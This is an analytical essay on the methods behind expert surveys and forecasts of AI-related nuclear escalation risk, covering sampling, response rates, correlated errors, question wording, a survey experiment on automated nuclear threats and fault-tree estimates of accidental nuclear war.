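The best evidence that specialists forecast better covers much longer periods. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which states would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The study did not compare specialists with superforecasters, and the spread of nuclear weapons is slower and more visible than the start of a war. The researchers also tested alternative histories and found that the specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

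Earlier forecasts of nuclear use are also hard to check. In the 2005 Lugar Survey, the median estimate among 79 specialists was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but events with a 20 per cent chance should fail to happen four times out of five, so the specialists may have been right.

The 2024 forecasts will be no easier to judge. If no catastrophe happens by 2045, someone who trusts both groups equally today should then favour the superforecasters by only 51 to 49. Williams and colleagues therefore included questions that resolve in 2026 and 2030. They also scored participants on how well they predicted the experts' median answers. This method can produce forecasts as accurate as those made when people are rewarded for being right about events, but it also rewards participants for predicting a mistake that most of the experts share.

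For many policy decisions, the dispute between experts and superforecasters matters less than it seems. The median expert expected fail-safe reviews to reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, defined as more than 10 million deaths, by 0.5 percentage points. The median superforecaster expected a reduction of 0.1 points, but even that would save more than 10,000 lives on average. Which group a government believes should therefore affect how much it spends on such reviews far more than whether it holds them.

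## How to judge who answered

The percentages in a survey describe the people who answered it, so before applying them to specialists in general, a reader needs to check whom the researchers counted as experts, where they found the names, how many people they invited, how many replied and which groups are missing. Response rates in this field are mostly low, and one published figure makes a response rate of about 3 per cent look like 68 per cent. Even if everyone replied, specialists who learned from the same articles would tend to make the same mistakes, so 85 of them may provide little more information than nine who worked separately.

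### Who counts as an expert

Judging whether AI makes nuclear escalation more likely takes knowledge of both AI and nuclear forces, and few people know both well. In their 2026 survey of American practitioners, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked all 111 respondents about US–China escalation, but the nuclear section was optional and only 42 people answered it. The finding that half of respondents are concerned about AI in NC3 therefore comes from those 42 people, of whom 21 were concerned and nine took a positive view.

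At most 17 of the 111 named chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as an area of expertise, so at least 25 of the 42 came from other fields, mostly defence. It would therefore be wrong to cite the result as the view of nuclear specialists. The answers from people in other fields can still be useful, since someone who has spent a career on military command systems may understand NC3 better than an expert on arms treaties.

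Some researchers ask respondents to rate their own knowledge. *Emergence and Convergence* (Bajema 2018) reports on a survey that the US National Defense University ran in the second half of 2016 about how new technologies might help states or terrorists to develop and use weapons of mass destruction. On advanced robotics, 59 per cent of those who rated themselves chose "uninformed" or "informed layman", and 4 per cent chose "expert". The university had invited the respondents as subject-matter experts, but most of them were probably experts in something else, as biology was the most common scientific background.

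### How researchers find names

The most transparent method is to list the experts before sending any invitations. *New dots on the security horizon* (de Bruijne, Meijnders and Héau, 2017), a survey by the Clingendael Institute in the Netherlands, used a list of 1,831 people chosen for their publications and their work at universities, think tanks, governments and international organisations. Researchers can then compare the people who answered with those who did not, for example by country or employer.

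Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others (snowball sampling). This method reaches people who would ignore an email from a stranger, as a retired general might. But people tend to suggest colleagues they respect, who may well share their concerns. The researchers acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. The project's name, the AI Risk Barometer, may have added to this bias if the invitations used it.

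Favaro's 2021 study of crisis stability also relied on personal contacts. The 2024 forecasting survey made the best attempt to limit the problem, by asking for nominations of people who would disagree as well as those who would agree.

### Invitations and replies

The response rate given for the National Defense University survey is misleading. Bajema reports that the university invited about 3,500 people, of whom 176 agreed to take part and 120 finished. The slides give a response rate of 68 per cent, which is the share of those 176 who finished. About 3.4 per cent of the people invited finished the survey.

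The 68 per cent figure is a completion rate, meaning that 68 per cent of the people who agreed to take the survey finished it. This helps readers judge whether the questionnaire was too long, but not whether the 120 respondents resemble the roughly 3,300 people who declined or never replied.

The survey is also a poor source on AI. Its five technology groups were additive manufacturing (3D printing), advanced robotics, nanotechnology, nuclear technology and synthetic biology. AI appeared only under advanced robotics, as separate items for "weak" and "strong" AI. The questions concerned misuse rather than escalation in a crisis.

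*Sample characteristics*, the documentation for an expert survey in five countries, uses one of the standard response-rate formulas from the American Association for Public Opinion Research. The formula divides the number of complete and partial interviews by the number of people in the whole sample, including those who refused or never responded. Of the 622 people sampled, 198 gave at least a partial interview, a response rate of 31.8 per cent. Only 96, or 15 per cent, gave a complete one. Both figures are legitimate, so a reader comparing two surveys should check whether they count partial interviews in the same way.

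The table counts only completed answers and divides them by invitations.

| Survey | Invited | Completed | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense University, 2016 | About 3,500 | 120 | 3.4% |
| Clingendael Institute, 2017 | 1,831 | 286 | 15.6% |
| Onderco and Zutt, 2020 | Probably 427 | 85 | 20% |
| Jaeck, 2021 | 145 | 11 | 8% |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 2026 | 350 | 111 | 32% |

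Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offered $150 to each person who finished the survey, which may partly explain their higher response rate. Payment can also reduce bias, because it gives people who aren't especially worried about AI a reason to answer. However, the 42 people who answered the nuclear section were only 12 per cent of those invited.

De Bruijne and colleagues describe their response rate as very high and say that 7 per cent is a good average for questionnaires. That is a fair defence of their effort, but five in six of the people they invited still did not respond.

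### What non-response could hide

Suppose, for illustration, that 68 of Onderco and Zutt's 85 respondents (80 per cent) said that new technologies raise the risk of inadvertent escalation, and that the researchers had invited 427 people. The other 342 did not reply. The share of all those invited who agree could then be anywhere from 16 per cent (68 of 427), if all the non-respondents disagree, to 96 per cent (410 of 427), if they all agree. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people who did not reply.

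Neither extreme is likely. It is more useful to calculate how different the missing people would have to be to change the conclusion. In this example, 80 per cent of respondents agreed, and a majority of all 427 would still agree unless the figure among non-respondents was below 43 per cent. That would be a very large difference, though it is possible.

The same test applies to willingness to reply. If worried and unworried specialists were equally common among the 427, worried ones would have to be four times as likely to answer to make up 80 per cent of the replies. The real result is that 54 per cent of American practitioners expect AI to raise the risk of US–China escalation. An evenly split group would produce roughly that result if those who expect AI to raise the risk were only a fifth more likely to answer than everyone else. A small majority in a self-selected sample is therefore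 weak evidence of a majority among those invited.

A low response rate, even 3 per cent, biases a survey's result only if the people who did not answer hold different views from those who did. The error equals the share who did not answer multiplied by the difference between the two groups' views. If 80 per cent did not answer and their level of agreement was 10 points lower, the published figure would be 8 points too high.

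Researchers could measure that difference fairly cheaply by telephoning 40 randomly chosen non-respondents and asking only the main question. Some would refuse again, but even 25 answers would help show whether the majority who didn't respond held very different views.

Margins of error don't account for non-response. A random sample of 42 people has a wide margin, about 15 percentage points on a result of 50 per cent. That margin covers only chance variation between random samples, and the 42 people who answered the nuclear section were self-selected.

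### Who is missing

Nearly all of these surveys included few Russian, Chinese or South Asian specialists. The practitioners in the 2026 survey were all based in the United States, and the Atlantic Council's latest survey reached almost no Russian or Chinese citizens. IFSH's *Forecasting the future impact of emerging technologies on international stability*, which announced the 2022 Hamburg scoring study, describes the study's participants as "30 international experts", but all were based in the West.

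This gap matters more for inadvertent escalation than for many other subjects. American specialists may have a good idea of how U.S. leaders could misread China, but they know much less about which attacks China's leaders would see as attacks on their nuclear forces.

Location may have influenced the answers in the Clingendael survey. Of its respondents on nuclear issues, 31 were in Western Europe, 16 in North America and two in Asia. They ranked the safety of nuclear installations in and around Europe as the most important emerging threat, ahead of a collapse of the Iran nuclear deal and a new nuclear arms race. That answer was reasonable in a survey about threats to Europe, but Indian or South Korean specialists might not have given it. De Bruijne and colleagues also report that researchers rated the North Korean threat lower than government officials did, but only four of the nuclear respondents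 worked for governments.

Jaeck's interviews and questionnaires include some views that a Western sample could easily miss. One expert said that, from a South Asian perspective, the situation was still one of classical deterrence and emerging technologies had not attracted much attention. Experts told Jaeck that some countries believe heightened risk makes their deterrent more credible. A government that thinks this way might choose to leave a danger in place, whereas most Western surveys treat higher risk as something every state wants to avoid.

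On the whole, Jaeck found that non-Western answers were close to Western ones, and concluded that structural barriers rather than differences of opinion keep non-Western experts out of the debate. How Jaeck recruited respondents may explain some of the similarity. Jaeck looked mainly for people at international organisations, think tanks and universities, and for people who had published in major international journals. These experts probably read much the same work as their Western colleagues.

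Few academics or think-tank researchers have direct experience of the classified warning and command systems that these surveys ask about. Chinese experts told Jaeck that independent researchers in less open countries get so little information and feedback from officials that they struggle to judge whether the public debate is accurate. Respondents in the 2026 American sample have more relevant experience, since 87 per cent had served in government, for a median of ten years. But former officials' knowledge goes out of date, and serving officials can't explain answers that depend on secrets. Even people with access to American secrets know only partly how Russian or Chinese systems work.

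### Professional interest in danger

People who study a danger may win grants and attention more easily if the danger looks serious. They may also have chosen the subject because they were already worried. Bajema observes that people in national security mostly view emerging technologies through a "risk lens", partly because they have no measures for evaluating opportunities.

Jamie Withorne argues in Inkstick's *When Emerging Technology and Nuclear Weapons Collide* that fears about these technologies are probably exaggerated. Withorne says that alarming publications and cautious experts reinforce each other, and that colleagues dismiss optimists as naive. Withorne adds that enthusiasts who mostly encounter good news can err in the opposite direction. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, in *Deterring or Spiralling*, agree that alarmist accounts often exaggerate, but think some specific threats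 are real, including those to second-strike forces.

Some evidence suggests that specialists do more than repeat warnings. In 2021, some of Favaro's respondents complained of "hype" about hypersonic missiles, which Onderco and Zutt's respondents had ranked as the most disruptive technology a few months earlier. The experts in the National Defense University survey gave mostly low scores to terrorists and other non-state groups. Bajema concludes that their answers do not support the "current hype" about such groups using gene editing to make biological weapons. Experts in both surveys may still lean towards pessimism, but they would not have given these answers if they simply wanted to report danger.

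### Why specialists are not independent witnesses

Specialists on AI and nuclear weapons base their views partly on the same literature, so their survey answers are not fully independent. If an influential article overestimates how well AI can find submarines, many of its readers will make the same mistake. The American defence analyst Brad Roberts, introducing a review of English-language literature for the European Leadership Network, describes an "explosion" of work on emerging technologies over the previous decade, aimed mainly at understanding their risks.

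Each expert's error in estimating a quantity can be modeled as the sum of a personal part and a part shared with other experts, which comes from common reading and training. Averaging many answers cancels most of the personal part, since some people guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce the shared part.

Statisticians measure the shared part of the experts' errors with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every pair of experts has the same correlation, the average of n experts is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 85 experts and a correlation of 0.1, this is 85 divided by 9.4, or about nine. Their average would typically miss by 3.3 points, compared with 1.1 if their errors were unrelated.

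| Correlation between errors | 11 experts | 85 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 85 | 1,000 |
| 0.02 | 9.2 | 32 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Nobody has measured the correlation among these specialists' errors, and doing so directly would require knowing the true risk. The value of 0.1 is an illustration, though not an extreme one, since it means that only a tenth of the variance in those errors comes from a shared source. The formula is also a rough guide because most of the surveys collected choices such as "increases the risk", not numerical estimates.

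Recruiting more respondents of the same kind soon adds little information. If the correlation between respondents' errors is 0.1, another 1,000 people from the same community as the first 85 would add the equivalent of less than one independent opinion. Eleven specialists whose errors were unrelated to that community's would add the equivalent of more than five, if the researchers weighted the two groups properly. This is the best statistical argument for including Russian, Chinese and South Asian respondents, provided they have not all learned the subject from the same English-language journals.

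The way researchers run a survey can also make experts' errors more alike. The National Defense University describes its survey as using the Delphi method, in which experts usually see a summary of their colleagues' answers and may then revise their own. This can correct misunderstandings and let experts learn from someone who knows more, but it can also lead them to agree on a mistake. If researchers collect private answers before any discussion and publish them alongside the revised ones, readers can see how much of the agreement existed beforehand.

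### When a crowd's average is reliable

Onderco and Zutt's title asks what the "wisdom of the crowd" reveals about nuclear security. In the classic example, the statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the middle guess of nearly 800 visitors to a livestock fair was within 1 per cent of an ox's weight. The visitors could all see the ox, many of them knew cattle, and they wrote down their guesses separately.

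Averaging a group's estimates works well when its members have some relevant information, their errors are largely unrelated, and those errors don't lean in one direction. If a crowd guesses an object's weight from photographs that make it look heavier than it is, the average will be too high however many people join. Specialists on AI and escalation have relevant knowledge, but they have never observed a nuclear exchange, and much of what they know comes from one another.

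On questions with two possible answers, a majority is reliable only if each person is also more likely to be right than wrong. If 85 independent people are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 97 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong just as often. When people are more often wrong than right, their independence makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A large majority is therefore good evidence about the world only if there is a separate reason to think that the specialists understand the question.

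### The case for surveying specialists

If only a few hundred people work seriously on AI and nuclear weapons, 85 answers cover a substantial part of the field, and a survey of thousands would have to include people who know little about it. This is a good reply to the complaint that 85 is a small number, but covering that much of the field improves accuracy only slightly. If the community had 427 members and 85 of them answered at random, the margin of error on a result of 80 per cent would be 7.6 points, compared with 8.5 for a very large community. A small community also makes shared errors more likely, because its members know and read one another.

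It is also hard to name a better group to ask. The public knows less about nuclear command, and serving officers may not be free to answer. In a survey, many people at least answer the same questions, whereas a government that consults three trusted advisers has a smaller, less independent sample and no published method.

The most convincing reply is that specialists' opinions are worth knowing even if they are wrong. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues base their survey on the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that many conflicts result from how leaders perceive a situation rather than from the situation itself. A mistaken belief can lead an official to recommend a dangerous policy, so a survey of specialists' beliefs is direct evidence about the advice leaders may receive in a crisis.

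For that purpose, it doesn't matter if respondents have all read the same work, because governments take advice from specialists who share that reading. Non-response is still a problem, since a president's advisers may be among the people who ignored the invitation. The argument applies well to the 2026 survey, most of whose respondents have worked in government, and less well to surveys of academics who don't advise governments.

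## How to judge what was asked

Even a representative group of specialists can give misleading answers to a badly worded question. Summaries of surveys often leave out the exact wording, so a reader should look for the questionnaire before relying on a percentage. The 2022 Hamburg scoring study is unusually open because Favaro and colleagues printed all 54 questions they asked about each technology. Readers can therefore find its faults easily, but surveys with unpublished questionnaires may well have more.

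### Faults of wording

Favaro and colleagues asked for one set of scores on "AI for C4ISR", their name for AI in command and intelligence. They described it as including early warning, intelligence analysis, simulations that recommend a course of action, and the use of AI to fake an adversary's sensor data or communications. Better warning might calm a crisis, but a forged radar picture might start a war. Most of the questions came in pairs, so an expert could record both a benefit and a harm, but readers can't tell from the averages which system the experts had in mind.

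Some questions also combine two things that could have different answers. Experts had to judge how far a technology could increase "the availability and quality of information" in a crisis. A language model that writes a hundred reports an hour, a tenth of them wrong, increases the availability of information but may reduce its quality. Another question was about "real/perceived military advantages" over Russia. Suppose an expert thinks that AI can't find submarines but that American leaders will believe it can. That expert could reasonably give a high score or a low one.

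"Emerging technologies" is the broadest category. Favaro's definition for the 2021 study, adapted from NATO's, includes technologies whose effects on defence and security are not yet clear. Respondents can hardly deny that such technologies add uncertainty, since the definition already describes their effects as unclear.

A missing comparison can matter just as much. One of the Hamburg questions reads: "To what extent could the technology reduce decision making time during a crisis?" For hypersonic missiles, the answer depends on what they replace. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 3,000 kilometres in about half an hour. An ordinary cruise missile needs more than three hours, but a ballistic missile needs only about a quarter of an hour. An expert thinking of cruise missiles would therefore give a high score, while one thinking of ballistic missiles might give a zero,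 or might reply that the hypersonic missile flies lower and so appears on radar later. With AI, the missing comparison is usually with people. An AI warning system may be riskier than a perfect system but safer than a tired officer.

Favaro and colleagues asked how mature each technology was in 2021 and would be in 2030 and 2040, but they gave no date for the crisis questions within the study's overall period, which runs to 2040. An expert may have imagined the next few years when scoring AI for cyber operations, which respondents already considered nearly ready in 2021, and the late 2030s when scoring quantum technology. It is also unclear from the instructions whether the "theoretical crisis situation" that includes the United States, Russia and China is one crisis with three sides or two separate crises.

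Questions about direction alone, such as Jaeck's on inadvertent escalation, don't measure the size of the effect. The Hamburg scale of 0 to 5 lets experts rate size, but its impact questions are about what a technology *could* do, not what it probably will do. An expert might give a forged presidential order the maximum score for the damage it could cause and still consider it extremely unlikely.

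Even specialists can treat inadvertent escalation and nuclear accidents as much the same thing. In *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) predicted that people would expect more nuclear accidents if a computer controlled the launch. They define an accident as mistaken nuclear use when nobody has crossed a red line. As initial evidence, they cite Onderco and Zutt's survey, in which a large majority of the 85 experts believed that emerging technologies increase the risk of *inadvertent escalation*. In the strict sense, though, inadvertent escalation happens when a state crosses a red line without realising it. Survey respondents with only a minute for each question can probably confuse the two as well, unless the questionnaire gives a definition.

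Finally, some questions don't let experts say that a technology reduces risk. In an article for the European Leadership Network, Onderco and Zutt describe their experts as ranking technologies by how disruptive they were. An expert who thought AI would make nuclear forces safer could only rank it low, alongside technologies that make no difference. AI came last of the three technologies, but we can't tell from the ranking how much of that result reflects optimism about AI and how much reflects a belief that it makes no difference. The Hamburg study mostly avoided this problem by pairing its questions.

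### Anchoring and availability

People estimating an unfamiliar quantity tend to stay close to any number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. In a 1970s experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65.

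The Hamburg experts expected all twelve technologies to be ready for use in the United States, Russia and China by 2040, the last date on the questionnaire. Favaro and colleagues suspect that their choice of end date influenced this result. The experts expected only half of the technologies to be ready by 2030, so they were not simply agreeing with every date they saw. Researchers could test for anchoring by giving half the experts an end date of 2035 and the other half 2050. If both groups expected everything to be ready by their own end date, the forecasts would reflect the questionnaire more than the technology.

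The order of the questions may also have influenced the crisis scores. Experts forecast each technology's maturity first, partly as a basis for the questions about its impact. Someone who has just predicted that a system will be proven in operation by 2040 is likely to picture it working properly when scoring its effects. Many of the worries about AI in a crisis concern systems that don't work properly, so this order could have led the experts to rate AI as safer than they otherwise would have.

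Availability is the tendency to think something likely because examples come easily to mind. The Hamburg survey took place in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Favaro and colleagues speculate that this timing might help explain the scores for synthetic biology, which can be used to create new pathogens. The published labels fit this explanation only partly, since experts expected synthetic biology to weaken arms race stability and humanitarian principles but to strengthen crisis stability.

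Hypersonic missiles may be a better example, since they were in the news when Onderco and Zutt's experts ranked them first. But they were in the news because Russia had announced a new weapon, so a single survey can't separate the effect of the publicity from a sensible reaction to the announcement.

### Percentages and very small probabilities

When a probability is very small, the format of the answer can matter more than anything else. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes public surveys that accompanied the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. When 912 college graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that humanity would die out by 2100.

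In a follow-up, the institute asked members of the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". It first showed them ten examples, including the chance of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and of a newborn becoming an American president (1 in 10 million).

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
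| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The institute changed the format and the examples together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Respondents who had just read about lightning and presidents may have anchored on the numbers in those examples. People who write percentages may also anchor on the whole numbers from 1 to 99, which would raise their estimates of anything rarer than 1 in 100.

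These results come from members of the public. Specialists are probably affected less, though it is unknown how much less, because many already have a figure in mind and superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities. But even a 750-fold effect, a thousandth of the one in the table, would reduce the nuclear experts' estimate of a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2045 to about 1 in 15,000. At a constant rate, that is one catastrophe in roughly 300,000 years, which would be very hard to defend. The low answers may therefore be as distorted as the high ones, and researchers can't fix the problem just by replacing percentages with odds.

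The format probably matters most for the smallest risks. If some experts in the 2024 forecasting survey chose 1 per cent as the smallest convenient number, the format could explain part of the thirteenfold gap between experts and superforecasters on detonations after a false alarm. It is a much weaker explanation for the fivefold gap on nuclear catastrophe, because many experts gave figures far above 1 per cent.

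*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using frequencies for risks below 1 per cent, where percentages need decimals, but advises against comparing figures in the "1 in X" form. Readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. A fixed denominator, such as 20 in 10,000 against 14 in 10,000, avoids that mistake. Giving the same figure in more than one format is also sensible.

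### The age of the surveys

The answers in Onderco and Zutt, Jaeck, and both scoring studies date from before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and before ChatGPT appeared that November. The AI in Onderco and Zutt's European Leadership Network article is mainly software that makes early warning and nuclear decisions more automatic. They object that machines, unlike people, cannot make ethical judgements or question an order. This objection fits a fixed automatic procedure better than a current language model, which can discuss ethics at length and sometimes refuses instructions, though not reliably enough to be a safeguard.

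The Hamburg questionnaire is somewhat less dated. It already covered deepfakes and AI that recommends courses of action, but its descriptions do not mention a general-purpose system that can write a persuasive intelligence summary containing invented facts. More recent work discusses this problem. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, for example, lists such "hallucinations" among the ways AI decision aids might fail.

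The change in AI mainly affects answers that compare AI with other technologies, forecast when AI will be ready, or score AI as an adviser to leaders. Forecasts of AI progress had a poor record even before 2021, according to a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala that Favaro and colleagues cite. Answers about flight times, anti-satellite weapons or attacks on dual-purpose radars depend much less on how good AI has become; a conventional strike on such a radar, for example, could frighten a government for the same reasons in 2026 as in 2020.

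The war in Ukraine affects other answers, especially those about Russia. The Hamburg experts saw the United States, Russia and China as fairly evenly matched in developing the twelve technologies, although some mentioned Russian corruption and a weak private sector. They also had no major war in which to observe many of these technologies. *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023), which uses the war as a case study, argues that emerging technologies gave Russia unjustified confidence. Such overconfidence could start a war. The Hamburg questionnaire did include a question on whether each technology could make the use of force more likely by making it politically easier, but this came under humanitarian principles, separate from the questions on crisis stability.

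An old survey is still good evidence of what specialists thought at the time. Repeating its questions is the only way to find out whether they have changed their minds. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the 2020 or 2021 questionnaires, so differences between their results and those of the 2026 survey could come from new opinions, new respondents or new wording.

### An experiment on automated nuclear threats

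Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving people two versions of a scenario that differ in only one respect. If the versions are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike on average, so a large difference between their answers can be attributed to the feature that changed. Schwartz and Horowitz used this method to test whether a nuclear threat works better when a computer controls the launch.

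The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Vladimir Putin warns the alliance not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Everybody first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the United Kingdom and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In one version of this threat, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, AI would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

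Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. In September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one of the two explicit threats. In February 2024, about 1,060 more did the same, but with milder wording that no longer said a computer would make the final decision. In October 2024, 117 members of the UK Parliament (MPs) read both threats in random order, with the milder wording.

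| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | 20% strongly opposed, up from 10.9% | Support about 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake | Over 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, not statistically significant |

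The second public survey confirmed almost all the results of the first, but the effect on people's willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. Among MPs, the pattern was almost the reverse. Automation did not make the threat more believable to them, and they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent with or without it, yet they were more inclined to back down when the threat was automated. The experiment didn't test why, but Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

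The public and the MPs disagree about accidents, and those results are the most relevant to nuclear risk. Schwartz and Horowitz think policymakers may have more faith in the testing a state would do before switching on such a system. Another possible reason is that each MP answered the same questions about both versions, and some may have repeated their first answer to appear consistent. The milder wording is a less likely cause, since the public still expected more accidents when they read it.

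Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the effects "meaningful but modest". The real effects could be smaller, because respondents knew for certain that the system existed, while a real government would have to consider that Russia might be bluffing. They could also be larger today, because recent advances in AI make an automated launch system more believable.

None of this measures inadvertent escalation. In the scenario, Russia threatens deliberately and announces its exact red line, so a government that crossed it would know the risk. The question about mistaken use comes closer, but it concerns accidental launches and false alarms, and the answers show what British people fear rather than how often such systems fail. The experiment also covers an extreme use of AI that several nuclear-armed governments have disavowed, and leaves out the warning and analysis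 tools that worry most specialists.

Its relevance is indirect. If automated threats make opponents back down, a state has a reason to build a system that could later start a war by mistake. Such a system could quite easily cause inadvertent escalation, for example if NATO moved strike aircraft for an exercise without realising the Russian system would treat them as an attack.

Researchers could use the same design to study inadvertent escalation by randomly assigning specialists a crisis scenario with or without a particular AI system. With so few specialists, though, small effects would be hard to detect. If 85 experts were split into two groups and their answers typically lay 25 percentage points from the average, chance alone could easily produce a 10-point difference between the groups. Researchers could detect smaller effects by showing both versions to every expert, as Schwartz and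 Horowitz did with the MPs, but this would put some pressure on the experts to answer consistently.

### Rewriting a weak question

Jaeck asked whether AI improves or worsens the risk of inadvertent escalation compared with smart conventional weapons. The question is directly on the subject, but it doesn't specify a use of AI, a period or a size. The comparison is also odd, since a state can put AI into a precision-guided missile and have both. A better version might read:

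> Imagine 10,000 conventional wars between the United States and China, each beginning between 2027 and 2036 and killing at least 1,000 people. In how many would either side use a nuclear weapon in response to a non-nuclear attack that the attacker did not expect to lead to nuclear use? Give one answer for the case where (a) neither side uses AI to choose targets for conventional strikes, and another for the case where (b) both sides use AI to propose those targets and an officer approves each one. Everything else is the same in both cases. You may answer "I cannot judge" to either part.

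This wording describes inadvertent escalation without using the term, so respondents don't need to share a definition. They can also say that AI lowers the risk, by giving a lower answer to (b) than to (a). Two experts who would both have answered "worsens" to the original question can give very different estimates here. One who answers 200 and 260 expects AI to add 60 nuclear wars in 10,000, while one who answers 2 and 4 expects it to add only two, though that doubles the risk.

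The new question still has weaknesses. It leaves out any effect of AI on how often wars begin, which would need a separate question. Respondents may anchor their answer to (b) on their answer to (a), so researchers should randomize the order. The figure of 10,000 may encourage low answers, which researchers could check by asking some respondents for percentages instead. The question also takes much longer to answer than ticking a box marked "increases the risk", so a questionnaire could cover only a few uses of AI, and researchers would have to decide in advance which matter most.

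## How nuclear accident risk is estimated without a survey

Researchers have also estimated the risk of accidental or mistaken nuclear war without surveys. They count the years that have passed without such a war, multiply the probabilities of the steps by which a false alarm could lead to a launch, or reason from past crises. None of their models includes AI. Several of the estimates are near 1 per cent a year, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods share some of their numbers and each relies on judgement where historical evidence is lacking.

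### Counting years without an event

No state used a nuclear weapon by accident or by mistake in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025. Dividing zero events by 80 years gives an annual risk of zero, which is plainly too low. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed adding one to the number of events and two to the number of trials, in this case years, before dividing. That gives 1/82, or about 1.2 per cent a year.

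The "rule of three" gives an upper limit instead. Statisticians divide three by the number of trials without an event, so 80 years without an accident give a limit of 3/80, or about 3.8 per cent a year. At that risk, the chance of 80 accident-free years would be only about 5 per cent, and at any higher risk it would be lower still.

Neither figure should be read as the true rate. Laplace's rule assumes that, before any evidence, every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely, which gives an accidental nuclear war in 1946 a probability of 50 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on very low and very high risks and gives 0.6 per cent a year from the same record.

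The rule of three excludes high risks but not low ones. The probability of 80 years without an accident would be 99 per cent if the true annual risk were 1 in 10,000, and 45 per cent if it were 1 in 100. The accident-free record is therefore only about twice as likely under the much lower risk.

Both calculations also treat the risk as the same every year. Martin Hellman, the cryptographer whom NTI interviewed, disputes this in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter in a book from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. He thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10 per cent of all the risk since 1955, although it made up 0.13 per cent of the time. No military had modern AI for most of the 80 years, so the count can't show whether AI has changed the risk. A war that killed nearly everyone would also have left few people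 to estimate the risk, so survivors will tend to find a reassuring record whatever the risk was.

### Multiplying the steps from a false alarm to a launch

Engineers who study nuclear power plants use fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities when two failures must both happen and add the rates when either would be enough.

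In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a fault tree for inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They define this as war caused by a false alarm, so the tree leaves out accidental launches, unauthorised launches and inadvertent escalation in the strict sense.

The steps follow American procedure. A satellite detects what looks like hot gas from a missile launch, or a radar detects what looks like a missile in flight. Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, hold a Missile Display Conference to check the report. If a second type of sensor confirms it, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they have high confidence that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference with the president, who has to decide whether to launch before the incoming warheads can disrupt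 the response.

The model requires less evidence during a crisis, when a single alarm can reach the president if officers have not explained it in time. The analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, wrote that NORAD in effect gave satellites, radars and strategic intelligence equal weight, and that any two were enough. High tension could therefore replace one of the sensors.

| Input | Value in the model | Where it comes from |
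|---|---|---|
| Display conferences in each country | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Threat conferences in each country | 0 or 2 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Time needed to explain an alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Earlier analysts' estimates |
| Time available to decide | Almost none to 25.5 minutes | Earlier analysts' estimates |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | Most likely 2% a year, at most 6% | Hellman's count of past crises |
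| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that a leader launches in calm times | One-third on average | One case, in 1995 |
| Chance that a leader launches in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No cases |
| Chance of nuclear terrorism | A wide range | The 2005 Lugar Survey |

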